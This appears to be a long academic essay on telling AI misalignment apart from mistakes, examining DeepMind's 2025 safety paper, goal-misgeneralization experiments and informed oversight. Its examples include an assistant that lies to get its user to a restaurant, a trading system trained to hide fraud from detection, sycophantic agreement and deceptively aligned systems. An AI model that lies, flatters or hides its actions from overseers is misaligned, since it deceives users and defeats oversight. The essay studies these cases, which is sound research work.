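Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, put part of this contrast into numbers. They start from a standard decomposition of error:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the system's consistent deviation from the target, and variance is its scatter from one attempt to the next. Suppose the right setting for a valve is 10. A robot that sets it to 14 every time has a bias of 4 and no variance, so its expected squared error is 16. A robot that sets it to 6 half the time and to 14 the other half has no bias, because its average is 10, but its variance is 16, so its expected squared error is also 16. Averaging several attempts would reduce the second robot's error but leave the first robot's unchanged.

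Hägele and colleagues treat failures that are mostly bias as misalignment, the consistent pursuit of a wrong objective, and compare failures that are mostly variance to industrial accidents. They measured the share of error due to variance in several models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o3-mini. They used tasks including science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 samples per question. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that was due to variance. This held even between longer and shorter attempts at the same question, which were about equally accurate. Among the Qwen3 models, the larger models' errors were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy.

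These results count against the idea that capable systems will fail mainly by pursuing wrong goals, at least for models of that generation. They do not show that a wrong goal is harmless, because the measure gives only the relative share of each kind of error. Consistency is also an imperfect sign of a wrong goal, because a model that has learned a false fact will give the same wrong answer every time and would show up as biased, although it may be trying to answer correctly.

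### Two assistants and one booking

Two hypothetical assistants show how much the argument from correction can support. Alice writes, "Dinner with Bob on Friday, usual place." She means her flat, where they have been eating lately. One assistant, the misreader, is trying to do what Alice wants but thinks "usual place" means a restaurant she and Bob used to visit, and books a table there. The other, the booker, has acquired the goal of making restaurant bookings and has no view of what Alice wants. It treats her message as a chance to make a booking and reserves the same table.

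Neither the booker nor the misreader knows that Alice did not intend a restaurant, so under the strict knowledge criterion both have made a mistake. By Carlsmith's and Christiano's definitions, only the booker is misaligned. The objective criterion puts the booker in the same category as the 2022 paper's pandemic scheduler, which lied to get its user into a restaurant.

Alice then explains that she meant her flat. The misreader cancels the table and gets it right the following week, because her explanation tells it how to do what it was already trying to do. The explanation doesn't help the booker achieve its goal. The booker might cancel if training taught it to follow complaints with cancellations, or it might offer a quieter restaurant. Better language skills would help the misreader avoid the next misunderstanding, but they might only make the booker better at finding tables.

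The contrast is less clear if Alice says nothing and goes along to the restaurant out of politeness. The misreader will then repeat its error every Friday, as regularly as the booker would, so a system with the right goal can also make systematic and lasting errors. If Alice instead keeps cancelling tables, the booker could learn to predict which bookings she will keep, and then behave well until her wishes and its goal diverge again. Predicting what she will accept is a step towards knowing what she wants, so persistent correction may make the booker more aware without changing its goal.

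So the two assistants differ more in how they respond to correction than in how regular their errors are. Alice can fix the misreader by talking to it, whereas the booker probably needs its developers to change its goal. This practical difference supports the objective criterion.

### Whether the goals are real

Until Alice objects, the two assistants behave identically and differ only in their goals. A sceptic could reply that an AI system's "goal" is merely a convenient description of its behaviour, so there is no real difference between the assistants. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises difficulties for both usual ways of detecting goals. Behavioural tests depend on assumptions built into the definitions of "goal" and "agent", while tests on a network's internal states depend on what those states mean. In one study it discusses, for example, researchers trained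 classifiers on activations from networks with sparse and dense loss functions, and claimed that sparsity corresponds to goal-directedness.

If a goal is only a description of behavior, almost anything can have one. Hubinger and colleagues note that a bottle cap perfectly optimizes the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. Shah and colleagues' 2022 paper guards against this by using examples in which the system performs near-optimally at a non-trivial task. An agent that follows a partner across obstacles and remembers the route meets that standard.

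Another of their experiments had a less clear-cut result. An agent in a grid world earned +1 for each apple and lost 1 each time a monster caught it without a shield. It trained on episodes of 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present, so shields were useful. In tests of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters early on and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. But it could have favored shields even more strongly, so Shah and colleagues place its goal in the middle of a spectrum between "always prefer shields" and "prefer shields when there are monsters". Such an agent's goal is wrong to a degree, and the objective criterion would need a threshold that nobody has supplied.

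The sceptic's broader point is easier to answer. Some philosophers hold that beliefs and desires are just dispositions to behave. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) explains that, on this view, a language agent has beliefs and desires if it is disposed, overall, to behave like a being that acts on its beliefs to satisfy its desires. The misreader and the booker then differ before Alice complains, because they would respond differently if she did. Carlsmith likewise requires only that a system do something close enough to planning for people to predict its behaviour on that basis. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) also recommends describing systems as if they had beliefs and goals, since this can characterize their behaviour precisely without strong claims about their minds.

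Relying on dispositions makes the evidence harder to collect. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that successful behaviour becomes a weaker signal of alignment as systems become more capable, because helpful behaviour may also serve a misaligned objective. An observer who has seen only the Friday booking, or only the good behaviour before it, can't tell which assistant was responsible.

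Advanced systems might also have no unified goal, only competing heuristics that different situations activate. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that such a system could still be dangerous. Training selects heuristics for their usefulness, so some may favour gaining power or resources, and a network can learn to plan even if its training method involves no explicit planning. This is a good reply to the claim that systems without coherent goals are safe, but it does less to show how to tell whether a particular failure came from such a system's goals or from its lack of skill.

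None of this favours the strict knowledge criterion, because applying it requires attributing knowledge to a system, which is no easier than attributing a goal. Philosophers who reduce desire to behavioural dispositions tend to treat belief the same way. A sceptic who thinks the booker has no real goal should also doubt any claim about whether it really knows what Alice wants. To be consistent, the sceptic would drop both criteria and talk only about unintended or catastrophic behaviour, an option that Carlsmith mentions and leaves open.

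### Whether every biased system is misaligned

Critics may also worry that the objective criterion covers too much. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) defines misalignment broadly, as robot behaviour that violates the values of stakeholders or society even though the user means well. One of its examples is a robot that correctly plans how to pick up a bag of chips but grips too hard and crushes them.

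The objective criterion is narrower than this. If the robot was trying to deliver the chips intact and misjudged its grip, the failure was one of competence, as with the stock-market system. If it was only trying to grab the bag, its objective left out something people cared about. The complaint is therefore stronger against definitions based on unwanted behaviour, including the one that covers the threatening chatbot, than against definitions based on goals.

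Many ordinary cases of bias fall outside the objective criterion for the same reason. For example, a face-recognition system that makes more errors on some groups because it saw few photographs of them lacks an ability. Other cases are harder to exclude. Suppose a system that screens job applicants learns from accurate assessments, but most of the strong applicants in its training data came from a few postcodes, so it learns to favour those postcodes. If a little tuning would make it assess people properly, it arguably meets the 2022 definition of goal misgeneralization, and it would then count as misaligned under the objective criterion.

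A defender could accept that result, since the system reliably selects for the wrong thing, or could restrict the criterion to systems that plan or search. Hubinger and colleagues do not generally regard image classifiers as optimizers, and the screening system would probably be exempt for similar reasons. But the sphere agent might be exempt too, because nobody has shown that it plans.

To call a goal wrong, somebody has to specify the right one. Großmann illustrates the difficulty with an attempt to remove gender bias from a language system's word associations. The researchers removed the link between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female", so they had to judge which associations are harmful stereotypes and which are part of a word's meaning. This problem doesn't arise for the valve robot, because there is only one correct order of valves. But employers,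 applicants and regulators may disagree about what a fair screening system should select for, and the same system could then be aligned with one group's target and misaligned with another's.

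## The case for counting everything in the model and its training as knowledge

DeepMind's 2025 paper defines misalignment twice. Shah and colleagues write that they chose the short definition at the front, which includes the word "knowingly", for simplicity and brevity, and they refer readers to section 4.2 for a more precise one. The longer definition in effect counts a system as knowing anything that it or its training process contains, even if the system cannot state it.

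### Intrinsic and extrinsic reasons

Under the longer definition, a system's behaviour is misaligned if its outputs cause harm for "intrinsic reasons" that the designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict. Shah and colleagues infer that such a factor must be present in the system, in its training process or in both. An extrinsic reason is a factor in the system's surroundings that nobody told it about, and harm that depends on one counts as a mistake.

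A system need not be able to put an intrinsic reason into words. If researchers could train a probe to predict the factor from a language model's activations, the factor counts. Activations are the numbers a network computes internally as it processes an input. A probe is a small separate model that tries to read some property from those numbers. To test a bank's loan system, for example, researchers might record its activations on thousands of applications, label each application with the applicant's ethnic group, and fit a probe to most of them. A simple probe computes

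p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The result p estimates the probability that the applicant belongs to a given group. With activations (2, 1), weights (1.5, −1) and b = −1, the sum in the brackets is 1 and p is about 0.73. If the probe does much better than chance on the remaining applications, the activations contain information about ethnic group, even if the application form had no question about it.

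The longer definition requires the harm to occur *for* the intrinsic reason, so researchers would need evidence that the factor influences the system's decisions. A successful probe is not enough, because the system might encode an applicant's group without using it. Researchers could perhaps test for influence by altering the relevant activations and checking whether the decisions change.

Shah and colleagues divide intrinsic reasons into incorrect inputs to training, such as bad data or a flawed reward, and flawed cognition from other causes, such as inductive biases. They add that the two may not be clearly separable. According to the footnote to the short definition, "knowingly" covers harm by a model that has learned an "instinctive" bias, harm by a model that training has taught to "honestly believe" that its developers are wrong and some harmful action is good, and harm that a model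 makes no attempt to hide.

### Seven cases

Shah and colleagues classify the first six cases below. The classification of the anti-expert agent and everything in the last column are inferred from their definition. The last column also depends on the assumption that none of the systems represents its developers' objections.

| Case | Reason for the harm | Where the reason lies | Expansive criterion | Strict criterion |
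|---|---|---|---|---|
| A loan system rejects too many applicants from minority groups | Part of the model changes its evaluation according to protected status | The model | Misalignment | Mistake |
| An assistant praises an argument because the user likes it | Part of the model infers the user's opinion, and raters rewarded agreement | The model and its training | Misalignment | Mistake |
| A trading system commits fraud that it believes is legitimate | Training rewarded fraud that went undetected | The model and its training | Misalignment | Mistake |
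| A system jokes about death to a user at a funeral | Nobody told the system where the user was | The surroundings | Mistake | Mistake |
| A system designs a compound with unforeseen destructive properties | The compound's chemistry | The surroundings | Mistake | Mistake |
| A system recommends glue to keep cheese on pizza | It failed to recognize sarcasm | Open to dispute | Mistake, according to DeepMind | Mistake |
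| The sphere agent keeps following an anti-expert | It goes where its partner goes | The model and its training | Misalignment | Mistake |

On these assumptions, every case counts as a mistake under the strict knowledge criterion, including three that DeepMind presents as examples of misalignment. The strict reading is therefore not a good guide to section 4.2, even if the short definition suggests it.

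The loan system also shows that the expansive criterion covers more than the objective criterion does. A system that scores applications may have no goal in any useful sense, so its bias may not come from a wrong goal. Under the expansive criterion, it is enough that the bias is in the model and that the designers would reject it.

In the sycophancy example, Shah and colleagues cite an experiment in which users asked a model to comment on an argument and said whether they liked it. The model's evaluation agreed with the user's view 80% of the time. One possible intrinsic reason is that the model infers the user's feelings and lets them influence its verdict, without evaluating whether the argument is correct.

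The trading system learns from rewards for making money and penalties for being caught at insider trading. This training favours systems that avoid detection. Shah and colleagues suggest that it may also favour a system that sincerely thinks its trades are legitimate, perhaps because it forgets the fraudulent step. Another part of the model may still track whether an action is likely to be caught.

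Small changes to the funeral case would change its classification. If the user had mentioned the funeral a few messages earlier, the system could have predicted that the joke would hurt, and the reason for the harm would have been intrinsic.

### The agent that followed the anti-expert

The sphere agent went wrong because it kept following its partner. That factor was in the network, which the designers had trained to predict the partner's relative position, so it had something like a built-in probe for that property. The factor was also in the training process, where the partners were near-perfect guides. According to Shah and colleagues' 2022 paper, the designers would not have endorsed it. If the agent's wrong turns had caused real damage, as the valve robot's did, they would count as misalignment under the longer definition.

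When the agent incurs its first penalty, nothing has yet shown that its guide is unreliable, just as nobody had told the joking system about the funeral. Even a well-behaved agent would make this error, so it is better described as a mistake. After that, the −1 is in the agent's input. If the agent keeps following the guide, the cause is how it turns observations into actions, so the later errors are better described as misalignment.

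Not knowing what people want does not by itself settle whether a system's failure is a mistake or misalignment. The 2025 paper includes among possible mistakes a system that solves a small part of a larger problem without knowing the goals and constraints behind the whole. Suppose a coding system is told to speed up one function, and nobody mentions that the function must keep a log for the auditors. The system removes the log. Like the sphere agent, it has no representation of what somebody wanted. But the unstated wish was a fact about its surroundings, and the system would probably have kept the log if anyone had mentioned it.

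Section 4.2.3 of the paper supports classing the sphere agent's behaviour as misalignment. There, Shah and colleagues list only two sources of misalignment, specification gaming and goal misgeneralization, and they describe the second without setting any condition on what the system knows. Rohin Shah is first author on both this paper and the 2022 paper on goal misgeneralization, and three of his 2022 co-authors (Vikrant Varma, Victoria Krakovna and Zachary Kenton) also worked on the later one. It would be odd for them to move their own running example out of misalignment without mentioning it.

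The paper's definition of deceptive alignment makes it unlikely that a misgeneralized goal becomes misalignment only when the system learns that its developers object. A defender of the strict reading could say this, since a source of misalignment need not always produce it. But the paper defines a deceptively aligned system as one that pursues a long-term goal different from ours, "knows it is different from what we want", and deliberately disempowers people. The clause about knowledge would be redundant if every misaligned system already knew this in the ordinary sense. Dragan and colleagues, in DeepMind's announcement of the paper, likewise describe deceptive alignment as the risk of a system "becoming aware" that its goals do not align with human instructions, which implies that the mismatch exists before the system becomes aware of it.

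### Informed oversight

One reason to define knowledge this broadly is that people can then look for misalignment in the model. Shah and colleagues argue that specification gaming and goal misgeneralization are both properties of the system, so examining the model is enough to assess misalignment for specific inputs. To assess misuse, mistakes and structural risks, people also have to examine how and where the system operates.

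This leads to a strategy that the paper calls informed oversight. Overseers could rule out misalignment if they knew everything the system "knew" when it produced an output and always judged correctly whether to endorse that output. Suppose a system proposes a plan with harmful side effects, and an overseer asks what the main side effects are. If the system answers honestly, the overseer learns about the harm. If it decides to hide the side effects, that decision is part of its cognition, and an overseer with full access to that cognition would find it.

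The strategy needs an expansive sense of "know". Shah and colleagues compare the hidden contents of a model to unconscious biases, which affect what people do even though they can't describe them. An overseer who learned only what the loan system could report would miss its bias. The trader might honestly deny any fraud, because training had selected it for believing its own denial. Under a strict criterion, training a system not to notice its own wrongdoing would turn misalignment into a mistake. The expansive criterion would still count it as misalignment, which is probably the best argument for that criterion.

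Greater intelligence would not give an overseer the same advantage. In Arbital's *Informed oversight*, a strong agent B oversees a weaker agent A and rewards each of A's actions according to B's estimate of its utility. If that estimate is "efficient" relative to A (roughly, if A cannot predict its errors), A does best by choosing the actions that B would really value. But B may fall short of this standard even if it is smarter than A. For example, a pupil who copies an essay from an obscure book might get full marks from a much cleverer teacher who has never seen the book and so doesn't know the essay was copied.

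DeepMind hopes to approach informed oversight by using AI to help expose the reasons behind an output. For instance, two copies of a model might show a human judge the flaws in each other's answers. In his AXRP interview, Albanie described the standard as oversight as good as a human could provide if they understood why the AI produced an output and had unlimited time to reflect. An overseer who met that standard would see that the valve robot was about to open a valve because the operator had done so, despite a penalty for the last one. The overseer could reject the action even though the robot had no representation of its developers' wishes.

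Complete knowledge of the system would not reveal that the new compound is dangerous. Shah and colleagues compare the compound to ice-nine, a fictional form of water that solidifies any ordinary water it touches, and acknowledge that informed oversight would not address such a case. A failure is therefore meant to count as misalignment if looking inside the model could help reveal it, and otherwise as a mistake.

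This achieves a limited amount because it works only "for specific inputs". An overseer who watched the valve robot only with competent operators would see it copy correct actions, and might endorse every one of them. Somebody would still have to think of an operator with an outdated diagram to find the problem. Similarly, Shah and colleagues say in their discussion of safety cases that goal misgeneralization is a challenge for arguing from the training process that a system has the right goal, because it is unclear how to show that training covered enough situations.

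Inspecting a model also can't show whether its designers would endorse its reasons. Two banks could use identical loan systems and disagree about whether it is acceptable to count an applicant's age. Examining the system might reveal that it uses age, but the banks would have to judge for themselves whether that is acceptable. Shah and colleagues say they don't know whether informed oversight will work in practice, and in 2025 they described research on understanding models' internals as still "quite nascent".

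### What the agent is supposed to know

The expansive criterion also changes what the system has to know. In the short definition, the system knows that it is causing harm against the developer's intent. In section 4.2, it "knows" about the reason for its output. If a probe showed that the sphere agent's network encodes the partner's position, and further tests showed that this position drives the agent's movements, the results would together identify an intrinsic reason. But researchers could establish all of this without finding any representation of what the developers wanted. The agent would then "knowingly" act against an intention it does not represent.

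A defender could reply that the training process also counts. The sphere agent's reward penalized wrong spheres, so its training expressed what the designers wanted reasonably well. Together, the network and its training process contain both the pursued goal and the intended one. But this reply includes the designers' intent only by attributing to the agent something that was in their reward function. It also works better for goal misgeneralization than for specification gaming, in which the reward itself misrepresents the designers' wishes. A system that gamed a flawed reward would seem to "know" less about those wishes than the sphere agent does.

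The stretched sense is more natural for systems that, unlike the sphere agent, have the relevant knowledge but don't use it. Dragan (2024), in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, recalled that about a decade ago she worried that a robot told to clean a room would knock down a house of cards because it did not realize that anyone cared about it. She said that DeepMind's Gemini would now realize this, but that developers have no reliable way to make such knowledge part of what they train a system to optimize. If a robot built on Gemini destroyed the house of cards, it would be reasonable to say that it knew people would object, even if that knowledge played no part in its choice of action.

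In the same talk, Dragan, the last author of the 2025 paper, used "know" in its ordinary sense. She described a model that thinks people simply want a large number of code changes deployed and "does not know that it's misaligned". She expected people to have many chances to correct it because it would not try to hide its actions. She still called it misaligned, and she listed accidents as a separate threat. Her informal usage supports the classification that follows from the longer definition. But it relies on a distinction between models that know they are misaligned and models that don't, which the expansive criterion leaves no word for.

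### Whether the pizza advice is intrinsic too

If everything in a model and its training counts as knowledge, it is hard to see why advice to put glue on pizza is a mistake rather than misalignment. Training produced the tendency to treat a sarcastic remark as serious advice, and the designers would not endorse that tendency. The model probably also contained the information that glue is not food. Shah and colleagues say that assessing mistakes requires looking at the broader deployment context, but testers could discover that a model misses sarcasm without seeing any real deployment.

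The best defence of their classification is that the loan system contains something that responds to protected status, whereas the pizza system lacks the ability to recognize sarcasm, so a probe would find no sign of it. If a probe showed that the model had recognized the sarcasm and gave the advice anyway, the case would probably count as misalignment.

This defence fits most of DeepMind's examples, but the same failure often fits both descriptions. A system that cannot recognize sarcasm also treats every remark as sincere. The sphere agent follows whatever partner it has, and it also cannot recognize a bad guide. Both systems trust a kind of source that is usually reliable and then meet one that is not. If a missing ability makes the pizza advice a mistake, a defender of the strict reading can call the sphere agent's behaviour a mistake for the same reason.

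The penalties are some reason to treat the sphere agent and the pizza system differently. The agent kept following its guide despite repeated evidence that the guide was wrong, whereas nothing in DeepMind's brief description suggests that the pizza system received any such evidence. The pizza system might well have withdrawn its advice if somebody had explained the joke. But a penalty of −1 contains much less information for the agent than an explanation does for a language model, so the comparison isn't quite fair. The comparison also depends on how each system responds to correction, which is not part of the definition of an intrinsic reason.

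The words "in principle" create a similar difficulty for the compound. A system that designs molecules might contain all the chemistry needed to work out that one of them is destructive, but never do the calculation. In a loose sense, it could in principle have predicted the harm. Shah and colleagues evidently mean something narrower, since the reason they give lies in the environment, but they do not specify how much further reasoning a system may need before a fact no longer counts as something it knows.

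### Reading only the short definition

Someone who read only the short definition would probably conclude that misalignment is deliberate. In *On Google's Safety Plan*, the blogger thezvi called the four areas "kind of a taxonomy of fault". He paraphrased misalignment as "I have not been a good Gemini, on purpose" and mistakes as the same failure "by accident". This is a natural summary of the start of the paper, but it fits the loan system poorly because that system does nothing on purpose.

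The same reader would probably classify goal misgeneralization without awareness as a mistake, and might then misunderstand DeepMind's plans. Shah and colleagues exclude mistakes from the scope of their paper because they expect standard safety engineering to handle most of them. The reader could conclude that they also excluded goal misgeneralization, although their plan against misalignment includes robust training to address it.

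The footnote on the expansive sense of "know" would correct much of this impression. The footnote where the paper concedes that its misalignment category is narrow would help less. Its example of an excluded problem is a failure to align many AI systems with many people, which the paper would mostly class as a structural risk. The footnote doesn't mention systems that are unaware of having a wrong goal.

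Tracing the word "knowingly" to its source would not settle the matter either. Section 4.2 cites Ngo and colleagues when it defines misalignment as knowingly causing harm, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite them for a definition of alignment that doesn't require knowledge.

Where the two definitions conflict, the longer one should take priority, since Shah and colleagues call it more precise. They could remove most of the conflict by changing the opening definition of misalignment to harm that a system causes for internal reasons its developer would not endorse. The new wording would be about as short and would still need a rule for missing abilities, but readers would no longer have to interpret "knowingly" as including an agent with no idea what its developers want.

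## Whether remedies for mistakes correct a wrong goal

In the 2025 paper, Shah and colleagues expect standard safety engineering, such as testing, to work about as well on AI mistakes as on human ones. They name four remedies: more capable AI systems, keeping AI out of settings with extreme stakes, shields that verify the safety of an AI system's actions, and staged deployment, in which a developer releases a system gradually. They offer these for mistakes and do not claim that they work on goal misgeneralization. But classifying goal misgeneralization without awareness as a mistake implies that these remedies apply to it, so it matters whether they would work.

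### More capable systems

When a system makes a mistake because it lacks an ability, the obvious remedy is to make it more capable. For example, a system that recognizes sarcasm won't mistake a joke about putting glue on pizza for advice. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) explain why greater capability could backfire when the goal is wrong.

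They consider a system that plans with two learned models. A transition model, p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁), predicts the state of the world from the previous state and the action taken. A reward model, p(rₜ | sₜ), estimates how much reward a state brings. The system uses the transition model to predict where plans would lead, scores the results with the reward model and picks the best plan. If it fails because it predicts badly, a better transition model will probably help. But if its reward model is systematically biased, a better transition model could make things worse, because the system would plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

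Suppose a robot is meant to open chests in a maze, using up one key per chest, but its reward model counts keys instead. At first it can foresee only short routes. The best of them collects three keys and passes three chests, so it opens all three. With a better transition model, it also foresees a long detour that collects ten keys but leaves no time for chests. It takes the detour and opens no chests, although its predictions have improved.

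The argument shows only that greater capability could do harm. The better model might instead have revealed a route with ten keys and ten chests. Ngo and colleagues also use such planners mainly for intuition, since many AI systems do not keep their predictions and goals in separate parts.

A planning robot capable enough to work out what its developers want could still pursue the wrong goal. Current language models can often work this out, as Dragan's remark about Gemini and the house of cards suggests. The robot, however, would represent its developers' wishes in its transition model, as a fact about the world. It might correctly predict that the detour will annoy them, but its reward model would still count keys, so their annoyance would matter only if it affected the number of keys.

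The assistant in Shah and colleagues' pandemic story has inferred what Alice wants, and knowing what worries her even helps it choose a lie that will get her to the restaurant. Inferring what someone wants improves a system's behaviour only if the system already aims to do what she wants, or if her wishes happen to affect its own goal. Otherwise, greater capability may only make the system aware that its goal differs from what she wants.

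The case for greater capability as a remedy is stronger before the goal has formed. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) expect systems to learn proxies partly because proxies tend to use simpler features than the intended goal. They also note that agents with limited experience or computation often earn more of the true reward when they train on a proxy. A system that already had a good concept of what its developers wanted might therefore have less need of a proxy. Shah and colleagues (2022) say that larger models and pretraining can often improve robustness, but they also call for research on how goal misgeneralization changes with scale.

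### Tests that miss the wrong goal

Testing is more promising, since an unaware system will not behave better because someone is watching. But a reasonable-looking test can easily leave out the situations in which the system's goal and the intended one lead to different behaviour.

The agent that kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone had trained on 25-step episodes of the game Monster Gridworld. Shah and colleagues compared it with agents trained on 100-step or 200-step episodes, and with a random agent, over 100 episodes of 200 steps. The 100-step agent had trained on episodes long enough to include periods without monsters. It behaved almost identically to the 200-step agent, and once the monsters were gone it picked up shields at about the same rate as the random agent.

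The 25-step agent also had some relevant information, because in training it got a reward for apples and never for picking up a shield. But an agent that always preferred shields would still have done well in such short episodes.

A developer who tested the 25-step agent for only 25 steps would probably have found nothing wrong. The unfamiliar situation arose because the agent was good at destroying monsters. A staged deployment could also miss such a problem if each stage ended before the system had changed its surroundings.

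Gopher, the language model that produced the question "What's 6?", shows a different gap. Its samples all had two unknowns. It also handled expressions with one or three correctly and failed only when there were none. A tester who tried only one and three unknowns would have concluded that it generalized well.

CoinRun, a simple platform game, shows that a success rate can mislead too. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. Langosco and colleagues always put the coin at the right-hand end during training. When they placed it randomly at test time, the agent still competently reached the end of the level but generally ignored the coin.

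The agent often hit the coin by accident, however. In *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), a similarly trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Without that baseline, a tester might think the trained agent was looking for coins with moderate success. Shah and colleagues checked more directly in their own replication by making the coin invisible, and their agent's score barely changed.

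Langosco and colleagues also tried to find out what the agent was pursuing. Running to the right and running to the end wall look the same in an ordinary level, so they made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went straight through every time, which fits "move right" better than "go to the wall". However, the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall. It had learned a different proxy from the part that chooses actions, so a developer who inspected only the reward estimates would have misjudged what the agent would do.

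### How much variety training needs

Once a developer knows of a situation in which two goals lead to different behaviour, including it in training often works. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour in testing. In Shah and colleagues' replication, an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect them anywhere.

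The 2% figure does not hold for every task. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze, then widened the region where the cheese could appear. The agent kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) measured the required share in three grid worlds of their own. They trained agents in the standard way, on a fixed mixture of ordinary levels and "distinguishing" levels, in which pursuing the proxy reduces the agent's reward.

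| Task | Proxy goal | Share of distinguishing levels that standard training needed |
|---|---|---|
| Find the cheese, usually in the top left corner | Go to the corner | About 10% |
| Find the cheese, usually on a dish | Go to the dish | About 1% |
| Open chests with keys, when chests usually outnumber keys | Collect keys | About 10% |

They explain these thresholds by bounding the loss of an agent that pursues the proxy everywhere. Suppose rewards are scaled so that no level is worth more than 1, and training may stop at any policy whose average score is within ε of the best possible. The agent loses nothing in ordinary levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most α, the share of distinguishing levels. If α ≤ ε, training can stop at this agent's policy. For example, if 1% of levels are distinguishing and ε is 2%, training can stop with an agent that never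 looks for the cheese.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training against the worst levels instead of the average level. An agent's regret in a level θ is the gap between the best achievable return and its own:

regret(agent, θ) = best return in θ − agent's return in θ

A second algorithm, called the adversary, searches for levels with high regret, and the agent trains to make its maximum regret as small as possible. If the agent always runs to the corner, the adversary gives it more mazes with the cheese somewhere else. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if an agent can see the whole level and comes within ε of the optimum on this objective, it also comes within ε of the best score under any mixture of the available levels. A wrong goal would therefore no longer stay hidden just because the levels that distinguish it from the intended goal are rare.

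The practical versions did fairly well. In the corner task, all of them produced the intended behaviour when 1% of levels were distinguishing, while standard training needed about 10%. The strongest version worked in all three tasks at every non-zero share tested, down to 0.001%, but it used an exact calculation of the best achievable return, which developers will rarely have. A more realistic version used the highest return the agent had ever obtained in the level. In the chest task, one method with this estimate did worse than standard training. Chests were scarce in the distinguishing levels, so the agent seldom got a high return there by luck, and the adversary underestimated how far the agent fell short of the best achievable return.

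The guarantee also covers only the levels that the adversary can reach, and it assumes that the reward is correct in them. When the training mixture contained no distinguishing levels, the method could work only if the adversary could create some by editing other levels. An adversary that edits levels by moving cheese around a maze will not produce one with a pandemic in it. Shah and colleagues point out that training always has many fixed features of this kind, such as the absence of a major world war and the fact that quantum computers have not replaced classical ones. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a general lemma to the same effect, that training in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may lead to goal misgeneralization.

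Developers miss much smaller ambiguities too. Shah and colleagues cite an algorithm for classifying skin lesions that was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) observes that the mitigations generally depend on finding new inputs on which the system behaves badly. Human mistakes raise a similar problem, but testers can draw on a long record of human error, whereas they have much less evidence for guessing which accidental pattern a network has learned as a goal.

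### Retraining a goal that testing has exposed

If a staged deployment exposes a wrong goal, the developer still has to change it. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied what happens to an old goal when an agent trains on a new one. Their agents learned to reach an object with a particular shape and colour in a maze, such as a red diamond. Most then trained for a second stage on a different object, such as a black cross. Each stage lasted 3 million steps. Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, using 276 pairs of objects and 100 episodes per pair.

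The agents still valued features of the first object after the second stage, even when the second object did not have those features. When the two objects shared a feature, the agents valued the second object's new feature much less than they otherwise would have. For instance, an agent trained to reach red diamonds and then red crosses would tend to learn less about crosses because it could already find them by their color.

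In these experiments, the second-stage mazes contained only the new object, so nothing discouraged the agent from pursuing the old one. This suggests that developers should do more than reward the intended behaviour. To retrain an assistant that books restaurants regardless of what Alice wants, a developer would probably need to reward it for arranging dinners at her flat and also include cases in which booking a restaurant is possible but wrong. However, Brown and Young's agents were small networks in a toy setting, and the old goal may persist more or less strongly in a language model.

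They also built a simple model that predicted the agents' preferences from their training history with good accuracy. A comparable model for larger systems would help testers decide which proxies to look for before deployment.

### Asking for help

A developer who can't anticipate every unfamiliar situation could instead train the system to recognize one and ask a person. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tried this in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. Their agent had trained with the coin at the right-hand end and could ask an expert for its next move. The expert was another agent that had trained on levels with randomly placed coins. They ran each experiment on 1,000 levels.

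In one group of methods, the agent asked for help when it seemed unsure which action to take, for example when the probability of its most likely action fell below a threshold. All of these methods improved its score, but the agent mostly asked at the far right wall, after it had already missed the coin, and rarely when it passed the coin in the middle of the level. This makes sense if the agent's goal is to move right, because it would then be unsure at a wall where the level unexpectedly fails to end, but not when passing a coin.

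Trinh and colleagues then used an anomaly detector, which flags observations unlike those in training. This worked better, especially when the detector used the agent's internal representation of the screen, but no better than asking the expert for help at random moments. The random requests came earlier in the level, when the expert could still guide the agent to the coin.

To see how much room for improvement there was, Trinh and colleagues trained two controllers to decide when to hand over to the expert. They trained both directly on the test levels, which a real developer could not do. The controller that received the raw screen handed over 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The one that received only the agent's internal representation handed over 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent, and tended to do so near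 ledges. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all.

If an unaware system does not represent what its developers care about, its internal state contains no sign that it is about to miss it. This is a reason not to rely on the system to notice its own errors. A signal from outside the system, such as the raw screen, is more useful.

Shah and colleagues describe an alternative that does not depend on a single system being uncertain. The developer keeps several models that all fit the training data and has a person decide when the models disagree. In the flight-booking example, the two sets of weights would pick different flights from the new list, so the assistant would ask Alice. But many other sets of weights also fit her two past choices. If the assistant acts only when all of them agree, it will ask about almost every booking, and if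 it averages over them, its choice will depend heavily on how likely it considered each one to begin with.

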